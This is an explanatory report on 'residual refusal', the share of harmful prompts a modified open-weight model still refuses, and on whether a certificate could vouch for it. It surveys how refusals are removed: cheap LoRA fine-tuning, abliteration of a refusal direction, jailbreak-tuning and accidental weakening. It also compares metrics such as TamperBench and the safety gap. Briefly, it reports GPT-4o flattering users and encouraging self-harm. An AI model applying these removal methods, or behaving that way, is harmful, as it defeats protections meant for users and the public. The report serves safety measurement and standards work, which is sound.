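# Measuring the Safety That Remains After a Model Is Modified, and Whether a Standard Could Certify It

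## What are residual refusals, and what would a certificate vouch for?

A large language model produces text by predicting, piece by piece, what should come next. Its developer usually also trains it to refuse some requests, such as requests for bomb-making instructions. Both abilities depend on the model's weights, the billions of numbers that determine how it turns an input into an answer, so anyone who can change the weights can change how often the model refuses. Residual refusal is the share of harmful test prompts that a modified model still refuses. If a tester gives the model 200 such prompts and it refuses 150, its residual refusal is 75%.

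Many people now have reason to ask for that figure. A company may download a free model, train it further on its own documents and sell it as a customer assistant, and the extra training may weaken the refusals without anyone at the company noticing. A buyer, an insurer or a regulator would then want evidence that the refusals are still there. In other industries, such evidence is often a certificate that a product meets a published technical standard. Whether a certificate makes sense here depends on exactly what it would certify, which in turn depends on how models learn to refuse and how people undo that.

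### How a model learns to refuse

Developers build a chat model in two broad stages. In pretraining, the model learns language and many facts from a very large body of text. In post-training, the developer shapes how the model uses that knowledge. People write or rate sample answers, and further training rewards the better ones. This training also teaches the model when to decline requests. A large number of workers take part, according to WYSU's *These AI models are free, private, and will never say 'no'* (2026), a report by the US broadcaster NPR.

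For example, OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), released with two downloadable models, describes the safety measures built into them. OpenAI filtered some harmful text out of the pretraining data, especially text on hazardous biology. In post-training, it used deliberative alignment to teach the models to refuse a wide range of content. This method trains a model to reason about written safety rules before it answers.

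This sequence partly explains why refusals are fragile. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) reviews evidence that models acquire most of their core knowledge in pretraining. Refusal training adds refusals but deletes little of that knowledge, so someone who removes the refusals has a model that can still give the answers.

Models sometimes refuse for reasons unrelated to harm, such as when a question lacks essential details or asks for something they cannot do. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (Joad, Hawasly and colleagues, 2026) compared eleven sets of prompts that call for a model to decline, and found that different kinds of refusal correspond to measurably different internal patterns with a common core. Residual refusal covers only harmful prompts, so a model earns no credit for still asking for a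 missing detail.

Refusals are also distinct from filters, which are separate programs that a company can use to screen requests and answers when it runs a model on its own servers. Google DeepMind's *Gemma 4 Technical Report* (2026), on a family of downloadable models, describes safety tests that the company ran with all filters off so that the results reflected the model alone. Tests of residual refusal need to be run the same way, because filters are not part of the weights and the next user may not install them.

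### What open weights make possible

An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone can download, run and change. The larger of OpenAI's two open-weight models has about 117 billion parameters and is a 60.8 GiB download; the smaller runs on machines with 16 GB of memory. Once the weights are released, the developer cannot recall them. Casper and colleagues contrast this with April 2025, when OpenAI updated its closed model GPT-4o, learned that the new version flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm, and went back to the old one. OpenAI's model card for the open-weight models acknowledges that determined attackers could train the refusals away after release.

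The most common way to change a model is fine-tuning, which means further training on new data. The modifier supplies examples of the desired behaviour, and each training step adjusts the weights slightly to bring the model's output closer to them. Ordinary fine-tuning adjusts every weight, which takes a lot of memory. *LoRA* (2021), short for low-rank adaptation, introduced a variant that needs less. The method freezes each original weight matrix $W$ and trains a small correction, the product of two thin matrices, so that the model computes with $W + BA$ instead of $W$. A 4,096 × 4,096 matrix holds about 16.8 million numbers. If $B$ has eight columns and $A$ has eight rows, together they hold 65,536, or 0.4% as many. For GPT-3, a model with 175 billion parameters, the method cut the number of trained parameters by a factor of up to 10,000 and the memory needed by a factor of three.

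Low-rank adapters make it affordable for individuals to modify large models. OpenAI spent 2.1 million processor-hours training its larger open model, but Lermen and colleagues used an adapter to undo the safety training of Meta's Llama 2-Chat 70B for less than $200 of computing. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) cites this result and several like it, including one in which researchers removed a closed model's protections through the fine-tuning service its owner sold. Closed weights are therefore not a complete defence, though the owner of such a service can inspect the training data and cut off a customer.

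Abliteration edits the weights directly and requires no further training on harmful examples. Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, showed that refusal in 13 open chat models depended largely on one internal signal, and that a small edit could suppress that signal with little effect on other abilities. Joad and colleagues later found several signals rather than one, but they could also lower refusal broadly by suppressing what the signals have in common.

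### Accidental weakening and deliberate removal

Fine-tuning a model for a harmless purpose (benign fine-tuning) can weaken refusals that the modifier meant to keep. A plausible reason is that the model complies in every example in a typical business dataset. Training on those examples does not reinforce refusals, so the weights can drift away from the values that produced them.

Other people who modify models remove refusals on purpose, for various reasons. WYSU's report mentions security researchers and police who might simulate a terrorist attack, but also a member of a pro-ISIS chat room who claimed to have used an "uncensored" model to research explosives. The developer of one popular removal tool objects on principle to a few large companies deciding what a model may output.

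A certification test of the finished product helps a company that has weakened its model by accident, because the company would want to know. Someone who has deliberately removed the refusals will not apply for a certificate, so only the original developer could offer any assurance against that person, and only before release.

Deliberate removal of refusals happens on a large scale. *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) reported that Hugging Face, the main website for sharing open-weight models, hosted more than 6,500 models with tags such as "abliterated", "uncensored" or "heretic" in July 2026. Two months earlier, WYSU had reported over 6,000 abliterated models there, up from about 600 in 2024.

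Counts depend heavily on method. 10a Labs' *Uncensored Open-weight Models* (2026), a survey that ran to early March 2026, found 12,360 repositories, almost twice the July figure, because its researchers searched by keyword, went through the uploads of known producers and counted every copy. Only 3,471 of the repositories held original modified models, while 8,164 held compressed copies of existing ones and the rest held merged models and training datasets. The exact figures deserve some caution because a language model sorted the repositories and nobody checked its labels by hand, but the trend is harder to doubt. Producers released about 89 new originals a month before a tool that automates abliteration appeared in late 2025, and about 338 a month over the next four and a half months.

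These counts rely on uploaders' tags, not on measurements of refusal. A tag records what an uploader wanted people to believe about a model, and the uploader may have removed less than the name suggests. Stokel-Walker describes an abliterated model whose creator advertises that it refuses 7.5% of harmful requests. That is a kind of residual refusal figure, but it comes from the creator's own test. The counts also omit models that lost refusals by accident, since their makers had no reason to tag them.

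### Standards, conformity assessment and certificates

A technical standard is a document that sets requirements for a product or process, often with tests to show whether they are met. Committees of companies, researchers and public bodies write most standards, under organisations such as the International Organization for Standardization (ISO). Checking a product or process against the requirements is called conformity assessment. The maker can do this and declare the result, or an outside body can do it. If the product passes, the outside body can issue a certificate, a written statement that a named product meets a named standard, usually with a date and a defined scope.

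A certificate is only as useful as the requirement behind it. A laboratory can check whether a model refuses at least 95% of a specified set of prompts under specified conditions, but not whether the model "is safe". A certificate that used those words would not tell readers what the laboratory had tested.

Standards are voluntary, but a law or contract can make one compulsory without changing its wording. In the United States, the National Fire Protection Association, a private non-profit, publishes the National Electrical Code but cannot compel electricians to follow it. States and cities make the code compulsory by adopting it into law. A contract can do the same on a smaller scale. For example, a bank could require every chatbot supplier to hold a particular certificate, and a supplier without one would be in breach.

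Certification of manufactured goods depends on every unit being the same. A laboratory tests a sample kettle, and the certificate covers every kettle the factory makes to that design, but not one that its owner has rewired. People download open-weight models in large part to modify them, so an issuer has to decide whether it is vouching for one modified version or for the original model under whatever modifications may follow.

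### Two claims of very different difficulty

The more modest claim, residual refusal, is that a particular modified model with a fixed set of weights still refuses harmful prompts. A tester can identify the model by a cryptographic hash, a short code computed from a file that in practice changes whenever the file does. The tester runs a set of harmful prompts, a grader labels the responses, and the model passes if the share of refusals reaches the required level. The prompts may be poorly chosen and the grader may make mistakes, but these errors concern a single model, and anyone with access to the weights can repeat the measurement.

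Even this claim holds only until the next round of fine-tuning, and perhaps only until the model is compressed. The compressed copies in the 10a Labs survey store each weight with less precision so that the model fits on consumer hardware, and Casper and colleagues list such compression among the changes that can impair a model's safety. The survey found an average of 2.4 compressed copies for every original, so a standard would have to state whether a result for the original also applies to its copies or whether each copy needs its own test.

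The more ambitious claim concerns tamper resistance, meaning how well a model's safeguards withstand changes to its weights or internal states. It asserts that an original model will keep refusing after modifications that nobody has made yet. Write $R$ for residual refusal, $t$ for the required level and $M$ for the original model. The modest claim is a single inequality about one modified model $M'$:

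$$R(M') \ge t$$

The ambitious claim requires the inequality to hold for every modification $m$ in some permitted set $S$:

$$R(m(M)) \ge t \quad \text{for all } m \in S$$

A single successful attack can disprove a claim about the worst case, but failed attacks can't prove it, because a tester can try only some members of $S$. Suppose the most damaging of twenty attempts reduces residual refusal to 80%. The worst case is then 80% or lower, but the tester doesn't know how much lower, since a twenty-first attempt might reduce the figure to 5%.

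The set $S$ also needs a boundary. Casper and colleagues write that people can undo any model's safeguards with enough fine-tuning on enough data, so a defence can at best make the job onerous. A meaningful claim must therefore state the modification budget it covers, including the amount of data, the amount of computing and the number of attempts. Even a budget that sounds generous may be small in practice, since Casper and colleagues point out that an attack of several thousand training steps may take minutes and cost tens of dollars.

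Even within any such boundary, there are too many possible modifications to test one by one. Fine-tuning runs differ in their data, length and training algorithm, and modifiers can also prune a model, merge it with another or train a second model to imitate it. Resistance to one method is poor evidence of resistance to another. Casper and colleagues observe that researchers often report defences withstanding thousands or tens of thousands of hostile training examples, but the best defences they know of held for only several hundred training steps when other teams attacked them. Developers tend to test their defences against attacks they already expect.

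New methods arrive after release, too. Meta published its Llama 2 chat models in July 2023. Even if a certificate issued that month had rested on the most careful fine-tuning tests available, it would not have covered abliteration, which Arditi and colleagues demonstrated on those models a year later. A developer can patch a closed model when a new method appears. The UK AI Security Institute's *Managing risks from increasingly capable open-weight AI systems* notes that halting downloads of an open-weight model can slow its spread but cannot roll back the release.

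A certificate is easier to support if it covers only benign fine-tuning. Modifiers who want to keep the refusals aren't searching for the change that removes the most of them, so a buyer learns more from typical results than from the worst one. A tester can estimate typical results from a sample of modifications, but the estimate holds only for modifications that resemble the sample.

OpenAI instead assumed that attackers could train away its open models' refusals. It fine-tuned the larger model for harmful use, measured how capable it became in biology, chemistry and cyberattack, and concluded that it stayed below OpenAI's threshold for high risk. This test provides assurance about what the model can do once its refusals are gone. Casper and colleagues knew of no other leading open-weight model whose developer had reported such a test before release.

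Filtering dangerous material out of the pretraining data also targets what a model knows. The UK AI Security Institute and its research partners found it more than ten times as effective against hostile fine-tuning as defences added after training. Casper and colleagues conclude from the wider literature that filtering can durably limit knowledge of whole scientific fields but does not make a tendency such as refusal durable. Lasting protection for refusals is still a research goal. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), written by more than 100 contributors from 13 countries, describes the safeguards of open-weight models as relatively easy to remove. Its priorities for child safety include safeguards that survive later fine-tuning.

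## Which numbers could express the safety that remains?

A pass mark of 95% means little unless the standard defines what the tester counts. Researchers use at least seven quantities to describe the safety of modified models. Nearly all are built from a few observations: whether the model refuses, how useful its answers are and how much it knows. The metrics combine these observations differently, so the choice of metric can determine which of two models looks safer.

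### Counting refusals

Residual refusal is the simplest candidate. For $N$ harmful prompts, let $r_i(M')$ be 1 if the grader labels the modified model's response to prompt $i$ a refusal, and 0 otherwise. Then

$$R(M') = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} r_i(M')$$

*Is Abliteration Getting Harder?* (Young, 2026) used the refusal rate as the main outcome in a study of ten open-weight models. Each abliterated model responded to 972 held-out prompts, and WildGuard, a language model trained to label responses, identified the refusals. The original Qwen3.8-27B refused 89.9% of the prompts, and after one form of abliteration it refused 14.0%.

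Residual refusal doesn't distinguish among the responses that aren't refusals, which may be working instructions, a lecture on ethics or gibberish. In the four larger pairs of models that Young compared, an automatic classifier rated 16.8% of the abliterated models' responses as neither refusals nor harmful. *Refusal Localizes, the Damage Relocates* (2026) reports a similar mismatch after fine-tuning. Its refusal and safety labels differed on 9,653 of 91,090 responses, and in 92% of those cases the safety classifier rated the response safe although it contained no explicit refusal. A tester therefore can't calculate residual refusal by subtracting the share of unsafe answers from 100%.

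Some non-refusals come from a broken model. In *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability*, Vishnubhotla, Dawkins and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned small models on multiple-choice and yes/no questions. Some of the models then replied to harmful requests with a single letter or word. These replies neither refused nor helped, but the safety classifier marked many of them unsafe.

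A model that refuses every prompt has a residual refusal of 100% but is useless. Testers can catch this by also reporting how often a model refuses harmless prompts, especially ones worded to look dangerous. Young included 350 harmless prompts. The original models refused between 4.3% and 22.3% of them, and the abliterated models between 0.0% and 7.4%, so abliteration also removed unnecessary refusals.

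Residual refusal also ignores where the model started. A figure of 60% could describe a model that lost a third of its refusals or one that never had more. Refusal retention corrects for this by counting only the prompts that the original model $M$ refused:

$$K(M, M') = \frac{\sum_i r_i(M)\, r_i(M')}{\sum_i r_i(M)}$$

Suppose the original model refuses 160 of 200 prompts and the modified model refuses 120, including 112 of the same 160. Retention is 112/160, or 70%. Dividing 120 by 160 would give 75%, because it would also count the eight new refusals.

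The correction can change the conclusion. Young asked whether newer models resist abliteration better than older ones. In the smallest pair, Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen3.5-4B, the newer model's residual refusal was 17.3 percentage points higher, averaged over the methods that remove a refusal signal directly. But the newer model had also refused 16.4 points more before editing, and subtracting that difference leaves 0.9 points. Retention was 13.5 points higher, with a 95% interval from −1.9 to +28.9. Depending on the measure, the same responses can support the conclusion that the newer model is much more resistant, no more resistant, or perhaps somewhat more resistant.

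Retention is also incomplete, because it leaves out every prompt that the original model answered. A model that refuses 20 of 200 harmful prompts, and still refuses those 20 after fine-tuning, has a retention of 100% and a residual refusal of 10%. A modifier can use retention to check whether fine-tuning did damage, but a buyer who wants to know whether the product refuses harmful prompts needs another measure.

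### Scoring the answers

The harmfulness score came out of research on jailbreaks, which are prompts worded to get past a model's refusals. Many researchers had counted any response that wasn't a refusal as a success. Souly, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks*, tried to reproduce a claim that translating requests into Scots Gaelic defeated GPT-4 43% of the time, and found that the answers were mostly vacuous or incoherent. Their alternative gives credit only for answers that would help someone:

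$$\text{score} = (1 - \text{refused}) \times \frac{\text{specific} + \text{convincing}}{2}$$

The grader, a language model with written instructions, first classifies the response as a refusal or not. It then rates how specific and how convincing the response is, each from 1 to 5. Both ratings are rescaled to run from 0 to 1 and averaged, so an answer with ratings of 4 and 5 scores (0.75 + 1)/2, or 0.875. A refusal scores 0, and so does an answer with the lowest rating on both scales. Souly and colleagues also supply 313 prompts in six categories of harm, and a model's harmfulness score is its average over the prompts.

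Models that behave very differently can have the same average score. A model could score 0.10 by answering one request in ten fully and refusing the rest, or by giving feeble help with all of them. The formula also has no separate term for factual accuracy, so a detailed, persuasive and wrong answer can score well. Souly and colleagues chose questions that a person with internet access could answer well within an hour. That makes the answers easy to grade and the test safe to publish, but a high score isn't evidence that the model could help with something rare and difficult.

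The score also mixes a model's willingness to answer harmful requests with its ability to answer them well. In *TAMPERBENCH*, a toolkit for testing modified models, Hossain, Kowal and colleagues (2026) compared two sizes of the Qwen3 base model after hostile modifications. The model with 0.6 billion parameters averaged 0.76 and the one with 8 billion averaged 0.84, although they refused about equally often (12% and 10%). The smaller model scored lower because it wrote worse answers. Bad instructions do less harm, so the difference in score is real, but it should not count in the smaller model's favor in a certificate for refusals.

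### The highest score within a utility limit

A harmfulness score describes one modified model. To describe an original model under attack, a tester can modify it many times and report the worst result. The difficulty is that a search for the highest score may settle on a model that says yes to everything and has forgotten most of what it knew. Hossain and colleagues therefore set a utility limit. If $H$ is the harmfulness score, $U$ a test of general ability, $u$ the largest permitted loss and $S'$ the set of modifications the tester tried, the metric is

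$$H_{\max} = \max_{m \in S'} H(m(M)) \quad \text{subject to} \quad U(m(M)) \ge (1-u)\,U(M)$$

They set $u$ at 10% and measured ability with MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice exam in 14 subjects with up to ten options per question. A model that starts at 50% must therefore still score at least 45%. When they removed the limit, one search selected a version of Qwen3-8B that would be of little use to an attacker, because its accuracy had fallen from 59% to 18%.

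The 10% figure is a judgement. Hossain and colleagues found higher harmfulness when they allowed a 20% loss, and the increase was clear for two of the smaller Qwen3 models. A single exam is also an imperfect but fair measure of usefulness. When MMLU-Pro accuracy dropped by at least 10%, scores on each of four other ability tests dropped that much in 79–89% of cases.

A relative limit can also hide damage done before the test begins. One model in the study, trained with TAR, a method meant to make safeguards survive fine-tuning, scored about 18% on MMLU-Pro before any attack. The same model without TAR scored about 45%. A further loss of 10% looks small when measured from 18%. A standard that uses this metric should also require the model's starting ability to be reported.

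Because $H_{\max}$ covers only the modifications tried, a tester who searches less will tend to report a lower, more flattering number.

For benign fine-tuning, a limit on lost ability isn't quite enough, because the person modifying the model wants it to get better at something. Vishnubhotla and colleagues argue that testers should choose training settings by how well the model performs its new task. In their experiments, harmfulness generally rose during the first two passes through the training data and then fell, while task accuracy was usually highest after the last pass. A tester who stopped training early would report a safety problem in a model that few companies would ship.

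### Steps and cost

A different approach is to measure how much work it takes to break a safeguard. If $M_t$ is the model after $t$ steps of hostile fine-tuning and $r_{\min}$ is the lowest acceptable residual refusal, the number of steps to failure is

$$T_{\text{break}} = \min\{t : R(M_t) < r_{\min}\}$$

Laboratories rate safes in a similar way, by how many minutes they withstand a burglar's tools. But unlike a minute, a training step isn't a fixed unit. How much a step changes a model depends on the learning rate (the setting that scales each change), the number of examples per step and the way the model stores its weights.

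The way a network stores its weights can change how long a safeguard appears to last. Suppose a network needs a weight $w$ but stores a number $v$ and computes $w = 0.1v$. Its outputs do not change. Under the simplest form of training, the factor of 0.1 enters twice, once in the calculated change to $v$ and once in its effect on $w$, so each step moves $w$ only a hundredth as far. The safeguard then appears to last 100 times longer, but an attacker can cancel this effect by raising the learning rate.

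*Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models* (2026) makes this objection to published results. It re-examines models whose developers had kept dangerous material out of pretraining, and shows that a change of parameterisation (the way a model's weights encode what it computes) can reproduce their apparent resistance in a comparison model and takes little compute. It concludes that filtering pretraining data this way may add little or no tamper resistance once parameterisation is taken into account. If so, the tenfold advantage that the UK AI Security Institute and its partners found for filtering needs to be reassessed.

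Money is a better unit than steps because attackers have budgets. A tester could add up the cost of computing, data, labour and failed attempts. A run of 5,000 steps that takes 40 minutes on hardware rented at $3 an hour costs $2, and forty such runs to find the best settings cost $80, in line with the tens of dollars that Casper and colleagues mention. The figure needs a date because prices change. It covers only the cost to the first person who breaks the model, since everyone after that can download the result.

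Both measures apply to one kind of modification at a time. *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses are Susceptible to Simple Attacks* (2026) reports that methods requiring zero training steps can get past safeguards built to resist fine-tuning.

### The safety gap

FAR.AI, an AI safety research organisation, asks how much danger the refusals were holding back. Dombrowski, Bowen and colleagues (2025), in *The Safety Gap Toolkit*, define a model's effective dangerous capability as its accuracy on hazardous questions, $A$, multiplied by its rate of compliance with dangerous requests, $C$. The safety gap is the change in that product when a tester strips out the safeguards:

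$$G = A(M')\,C(M') - A(M)\,C(M)$$

Multiplying the two makes sense because a model is dangerous only if it both complies with requests and answers them correctly. A model that could answer every request correctly but refuses them all scores 0, as does one that complies with every request but gets every answer wrong.

The two parts come from different tests. Accuracy comes from the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy (WMDP), a set of nearly 4,000 multiple-choice questions on biology, chemistry and computer security. Models rarely refuse these questions because they are mostly harmless in themselves. The toolkit also reads the probability the model gives each option, so it gets an answer even when the model would have refused. Compliance comes from open-ended dangerous questions, including 283 on biological weapons, and the StrongREJECT grader determines whether the model complied. A more direct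 test would use realistic weapons questions and check the replies against expert answers, but Dombrowski and colleagues knew of no such question set and thought that publishing one could be dangerous.

They applied the toolkit to Meta's Llama 3 models, once after fine-tuning on a small set of harmful examples and once after abliteration. The gaps below are calculated from their rounded results for biology.

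| Llama 3 model, parameters | Accuracy, before → after fine-tuning | Compliance, before → after fine-tuning | Gap, fine-tuning | Gap, abliteration |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion | 0.57 → 0.57 | 0.02 → 0.58 | 0.32 | 0.36 |
| 3 billion | 0.66 → 0.67 | 0.03 → 0.70 | 0.45 | 0.54 |
| 8 billion | 0.73 → 0.73 | 0.00 → 0.73 | 0.53 | 0.73 |
| 70 billion (version 3.3) | 0.82 → 0.82 | 0.18 → 0.78 | 0.49 | 0.66 |
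| 405 billion | 0.85 → 0.85 | 0.03 → 0.80 | 0.65 | no result |

Accuracy hardly changes, so almost the whole gap comes from compliance. Larger models know more, and the gap mostly widens with size. The exception is the 70-billion-parameter model, which has a smaller gap than the 8-billion-parameter model because the original already complied with 18% of the dangerous requests. After fine-tuning, the 70-billion-parameter model is still the more dangerous of the two (0.64 against 0.53).

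The smallest Qwen2.5 model, with half a billion parameters, is a more extreme case. It complied with 74% of the biology requests as released. Harmful fine-tuning lowered both its compliance and its accuracy, giving a gap of −0.15. In the rest of the family the gap was 0.03 at 1.5 billion parameters, 0.41 at 7 billion, 0.62 at 32 billion and 0.60 at 72 billion. A reader who saw only the −0.15 might take it for excellent protection, when the model had very little protection to begin with. The gap is therefore safe to publish only alongside the two products it comes from.

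The product has other limitations. A model that complies with every request but guesses on the exam scores 0.25, because the questions have four options. The exam also misses some kinds of damage. Harmful fine-tuning left the 8-billion-parameter Llama model's accuracy at 0.73, but the quality of its answers to ordinary trivia questions fell from 0.93 to 0.70. Dombrowski and colleagues acknowledge that the product may overstate the danger if a model is worse at dangerous questions than at the harmless ones in the exam. In *A Toolkit for Estimating the Safety-Gap*, a summary on FAR.AI's website, Dombrowski, Bowen and colleagues (2025) add that the toolkit covers only two ways of removing safeguards and that its small datasets may miss some of what a model can do.

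This number is useful to a developer deciding whether to release weights. OpenAI addressed the same worry when it tested its own open model after hostile fine-tuning. The number is less useful to someone buying a modified model, who wants to know what that model does now.

### TamperTest and its integral

Most of these metrics compare two moments, before and after. Dahlgren and Muhamed (2026), in *TAMPERTEST*, a workshop paper at the machine-learning conference ICLR, follow the model throughout the attack. At step $t$ of hostile fine-tuning they calculate

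$$\text{TRS}(t) = \text{Safety}(t) \times \text{Capability}(t)$$

and then add up the scores over all $T$ steps to get the tamper resistance integral:

$$\text{TRI} = \int_0^T \text{TRS}(t)\,dt$$

The attack lasts 500 steps, with a measurement at the start and every 100 steps after that. Suppose two models start with a score of 0.30. One holds that score through step 400 and drops to 0.05 at step 500, while the other drops to 0.05 by step 100 and stays there. Measuring only at the start and end gives both models the same result. Joining all the measurements with straight lines and averaging over the 500 steps gives 0.275 for the first model and 0.075 for the second.

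Multiplying safety by capability at each point in the attack, before adding up the results, also matters. A model that was perfectly safe but useless for half of the attack, then perfectly capable but unsafe for the other half, would average 0.5 on both safety and capability. The product of those averages is 0.25, but the integral of the product is 0 because the model was never safe and capable at the same time.

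Dahlgren and Muhamed tested eleven models with four sets of attack data, using 100 questions from each benchmark. Microsoft's Phi-3-Mini came first with 0.358, and a Llama 3 model hardened with TAR came last with 0.145. A score of 0.30 held for 500 steps adds up to 150, so to get results below 1, they must have also divided by the number of steps, which is missing from the formula.

"Safety" here is the model's error rate on the biology questions in WMDP, and capability is its average accuracy on three general tests. The calculation does not account for whether the model refuses harmful requests. This suits the paper's stated aim of measuring how hard it is to recover hazardous knowledge that a developer has removed, but the score is unsuitable for certifying refusals because a model that knows biology well scores low on safety even if it declines every request for a weapon.

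Applying the formula to a model that guesses every answer is a simple check. With four options per question, the model gets 25% right on each test, so its safety is 0.75, its capability is 0.25 and its score is 0.75 × 0.25, or about 0.19. Fine-tuning that leaves it guessing doesn't change the score, so its integral is also about 0.19. That would put it above the TAR model and just below Llama 3.2 1B, a working chat model with 0.194.

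The formula has the same problem with more capable models. A model that answers 75% of the questions correctly on every test scores 0.25 × 0.75, the same as the guesser. At 90%, it scores 0.09. A model that is equally accurate on every test can score at most 0.25, which it reaches at 50% accuracy. A model can score above 0.25 only if it is more accurate on general knowledge than on hazardous biology.

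The TAR model's result has a further oddity. Its average capability was 0.144, well below what guessing should give, and its average safety of 0.917 means that it got only about 8% of the biology questions right. Ignorance alone would produce scores near 25%. A likelier explanation is that the model often failed to answer in the required form, and Hossain and colleagues saw this in a TAR model that gave no letter in 22% of its exam responses. TamperTest counts such a failure on a biology question as safety. (The paper's text also gives the model's integral as 0.161, not 0.145, but both are below 0.19.)

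Small differences in the ranking deserve little weight. Changing the number of examples per training step lowered the integral of Llama 3.1 8B from 0.314 to 0.292. The paper describes a Llama 3 model with a defence called latent adversarial training as outperforming the undefended Llama 3.1 8B, but its lead of 0.005 is smaller than that change.

The TAR defence also shows how much a defence's rating depends on the metric. TAR ranks last in TamperTest, but in the tests by Hossain and colleagues it was one of the few defences that lowered the worst harmfulness score, by 0.12. The two teams may have used different versions of the model. Even so, a model that has lost much of its ability will tend to score badly on a metric that rewards capability and well on one that penalises only harmful answers.

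### One set of results, two winners

A hypothetical example makes the disagreement easier to trace. Suppose a tester gives two models the same 200 harmful prompts before and after fine-tuning. Each response counts as either a refusal or compliance, and neither model starts refusing prompts it previously complied with.

| Invented result | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Prompts refused before | 190 | 120 |
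| Prompts refused after | 120 | 108 |
| Average harmfulness of the answers it gives after (0 to 1) | 0.90 | 0.50 |
| Accuracy on hazardous questions, before and after | 0.60 | 0.80 |
| General ability, before → after | 0.70 → 0.65 | 0.85 → 0.75 |

The metrics split evenly:

| Metric | Model A | Model B | Looks safer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Residual refusal | 120/200 = 60% | 108/200 = 54% | A |
| Refusal retention | 120/190 = 63% | 108/120 = 90% | B |
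| Harmfulness score | 0.40 × 0.90 = 0.36 | 0.46 × 0.50 = 0.23 | B |
| Effective dangerous capability after | 0.40 × 0.60 = 0.24 | 0.46 × 0.80 = 0.37 | A |
| Safety gap | 0.24 − 0.03 = 0.21 | 0.37 − 0.32 = 0.05 | B |
| TamperTest score at the last step | 0.40 × 0.65 = 0.26 | 0.20 × 0.75 = 0.15 | A |

Model B does well on retention and the safety gap because it refused so little at the start that fine-tuning could remove few refusals. It has the lower harmfulness score because fine-tuning made its writing worse, though it retains its knowledge of the hazardous material. Model A does better on the TamperTest score because it has less knowledge of biology, and its refusals don't contribute to that result.

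If the test also had a 10% utility limit, the tester could keep Model A's result, because that model lost about 7% of its general ability. Model B lost about 12%, so the tester would have to discard this modification and look for another.

For a certificate about one modified model, residual refusal most directly measures what the certificate claims. It needs to be reported with at least three other measures: the refusal rate on harmless prompts, a test of general ability, and the harmfulness score of the answers the model doesn't refuse to give. The standard also has to specify the metric before anyone runs the test. If suppliers could choose it afterwards, the makers of A and B could each truthfully advertise their model as the safer one.

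## How much refusal survives fine-tuning?

Researchers have known since 2023 that fine-tuning can remove a model's refusals. Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023), in *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, trained GPT-3.5 Turbo on ten harmful examples through OpenAI's fine-tuning service. The training cost less than $0.20, and afterwards the model would follow nearly any harmful instruction. Ten examples with no toxic content, written to make the model prioritize obedience, had much the same effect. Harmless public datasets also weakened refusals, though less. The experiments covered only GPT-3.5 Turbo and one small Llama 2 model, so later work has had to establish how far the damage depends on the model, the data and the training settings.

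### Deliberate removal

The broadest test of hostile fine-tuning is TamperBench, a toolkit by Hossain and colleagues. They tampered in nine ways with each of 21 open-weight models from the Llama, Qwen and Mistral families. The models had up to 8 billion parameters and included five versions of Llama 3 that other researchers had hardened against tampering. Two of the methods were benign and fine-tuned the model on harmless text, one by adjusting every weight and the other with a low-rank adapter. Six were hostile. Two of these fine-tuned on harmful examples by the same two methods, one used harmful examples in French, and three were forms of jailbreak-tuning, which trains a model to comply when a request is framed in a particular way. The ninth method disturbed the model's internal representation of the prompt as it ran, without changing the weights.

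The outcome of fine-tuning depends heavily on settings such as the number of training steps, so a tester who picks poor settings can mistake a badly run attack for a robust model. Hossain and colleagues therefore ran 40 trials for each model and each kind of fine-tuning, with an automated search choosing the settings. After each trial they measured the modified model's harmfulness score and its accuracy on 560 MMLU-Pro questions. They discarded any trial that broke the 10% utility limit and reported the most harmful of the rest. They did this for eight attacks on 21 models, which produced 6,720 modified models, and ran the ninth attack with fixed settings because it needed much more compute.

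All 21 models had worst-case harmfulness scores above 0.74. Among models with 7 or 8 billion parameters and no added defence, the worst-case scores were between 0.86 and 0.90. One form of jailbreak-tuning did the most damage in 14 of the 21 models, with an average score of 0.84. Plain fine-tuning on harmful examples averaged 0.81 or 0.82, so an attacker gains little from the more elaborate method. Mistral-7B-Instruct scored 0.64 before any modification, so its final 0.90 partly reflects how little it refused to begin with.

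The refusal rate measures surviving refusal more directly than the harmfulness score, which also depends on how well a model writes. Averaged over the hostile attacks, Llama-3-8B-Instruct still refused 10% of the harmful prompts and Qwen3-8B refused 11%. Being larger doesn't seem to protect a model from these attacks. In a smaller test with 30 trials per attack, Llama-3-70B-Instruct reached a harmfulness score of 0.93 and Qwen3-32B reached 0.88.

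The utility limit excludes versions that have lost too much of their general ability. The version of Qwen3-8B that fell from 59% to 18% on MMLU-Pro without the limit had lost most of the ability the exam measures, since guessing yields roughly 10%. With the limit, a version counts only if it scores at least 53%, so the figure of 0.74 describes models that kept most of that ability.

That figure is probably too low. The automated search optimized only for harmfulness, and the testers applied the utility limit afterwards, so some of the 40 trials must have gone into models they then discarded. An attacker who searched for harmfulness and utility together might do better with the same number of trials.

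### Benign fine-tuning

For a company that customises a model, typical results matter more than the worst of 40 hostile trials, and TamperBench's benign test comes somewhat closer to measuring typical results. The testers fine-tuned each model on 1,350 passages from BookCorpus, a collection of novels. Llama-3-8B-Instruct then had a harmfulness score of 0.35, averaged over the two benign methods. But the testers again kept the most harmful settings they found.

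Cao, Lyu and colleagues (2026) studied fine-tuning closer to ordinary practice in *Harmfulness Remains Linearly Decodable While Refusal Behavior Degrades under Benign Fine-Tuning*. They made 138 fine-tuned versions of eight chat models with 8 to 32 billion parameters, using five harmless datasets and fixed training recipes, and counted how many of 288 harmful requests each version answered. In 84 of the 138 versions, the share answered rose by at least 10 percentage points.

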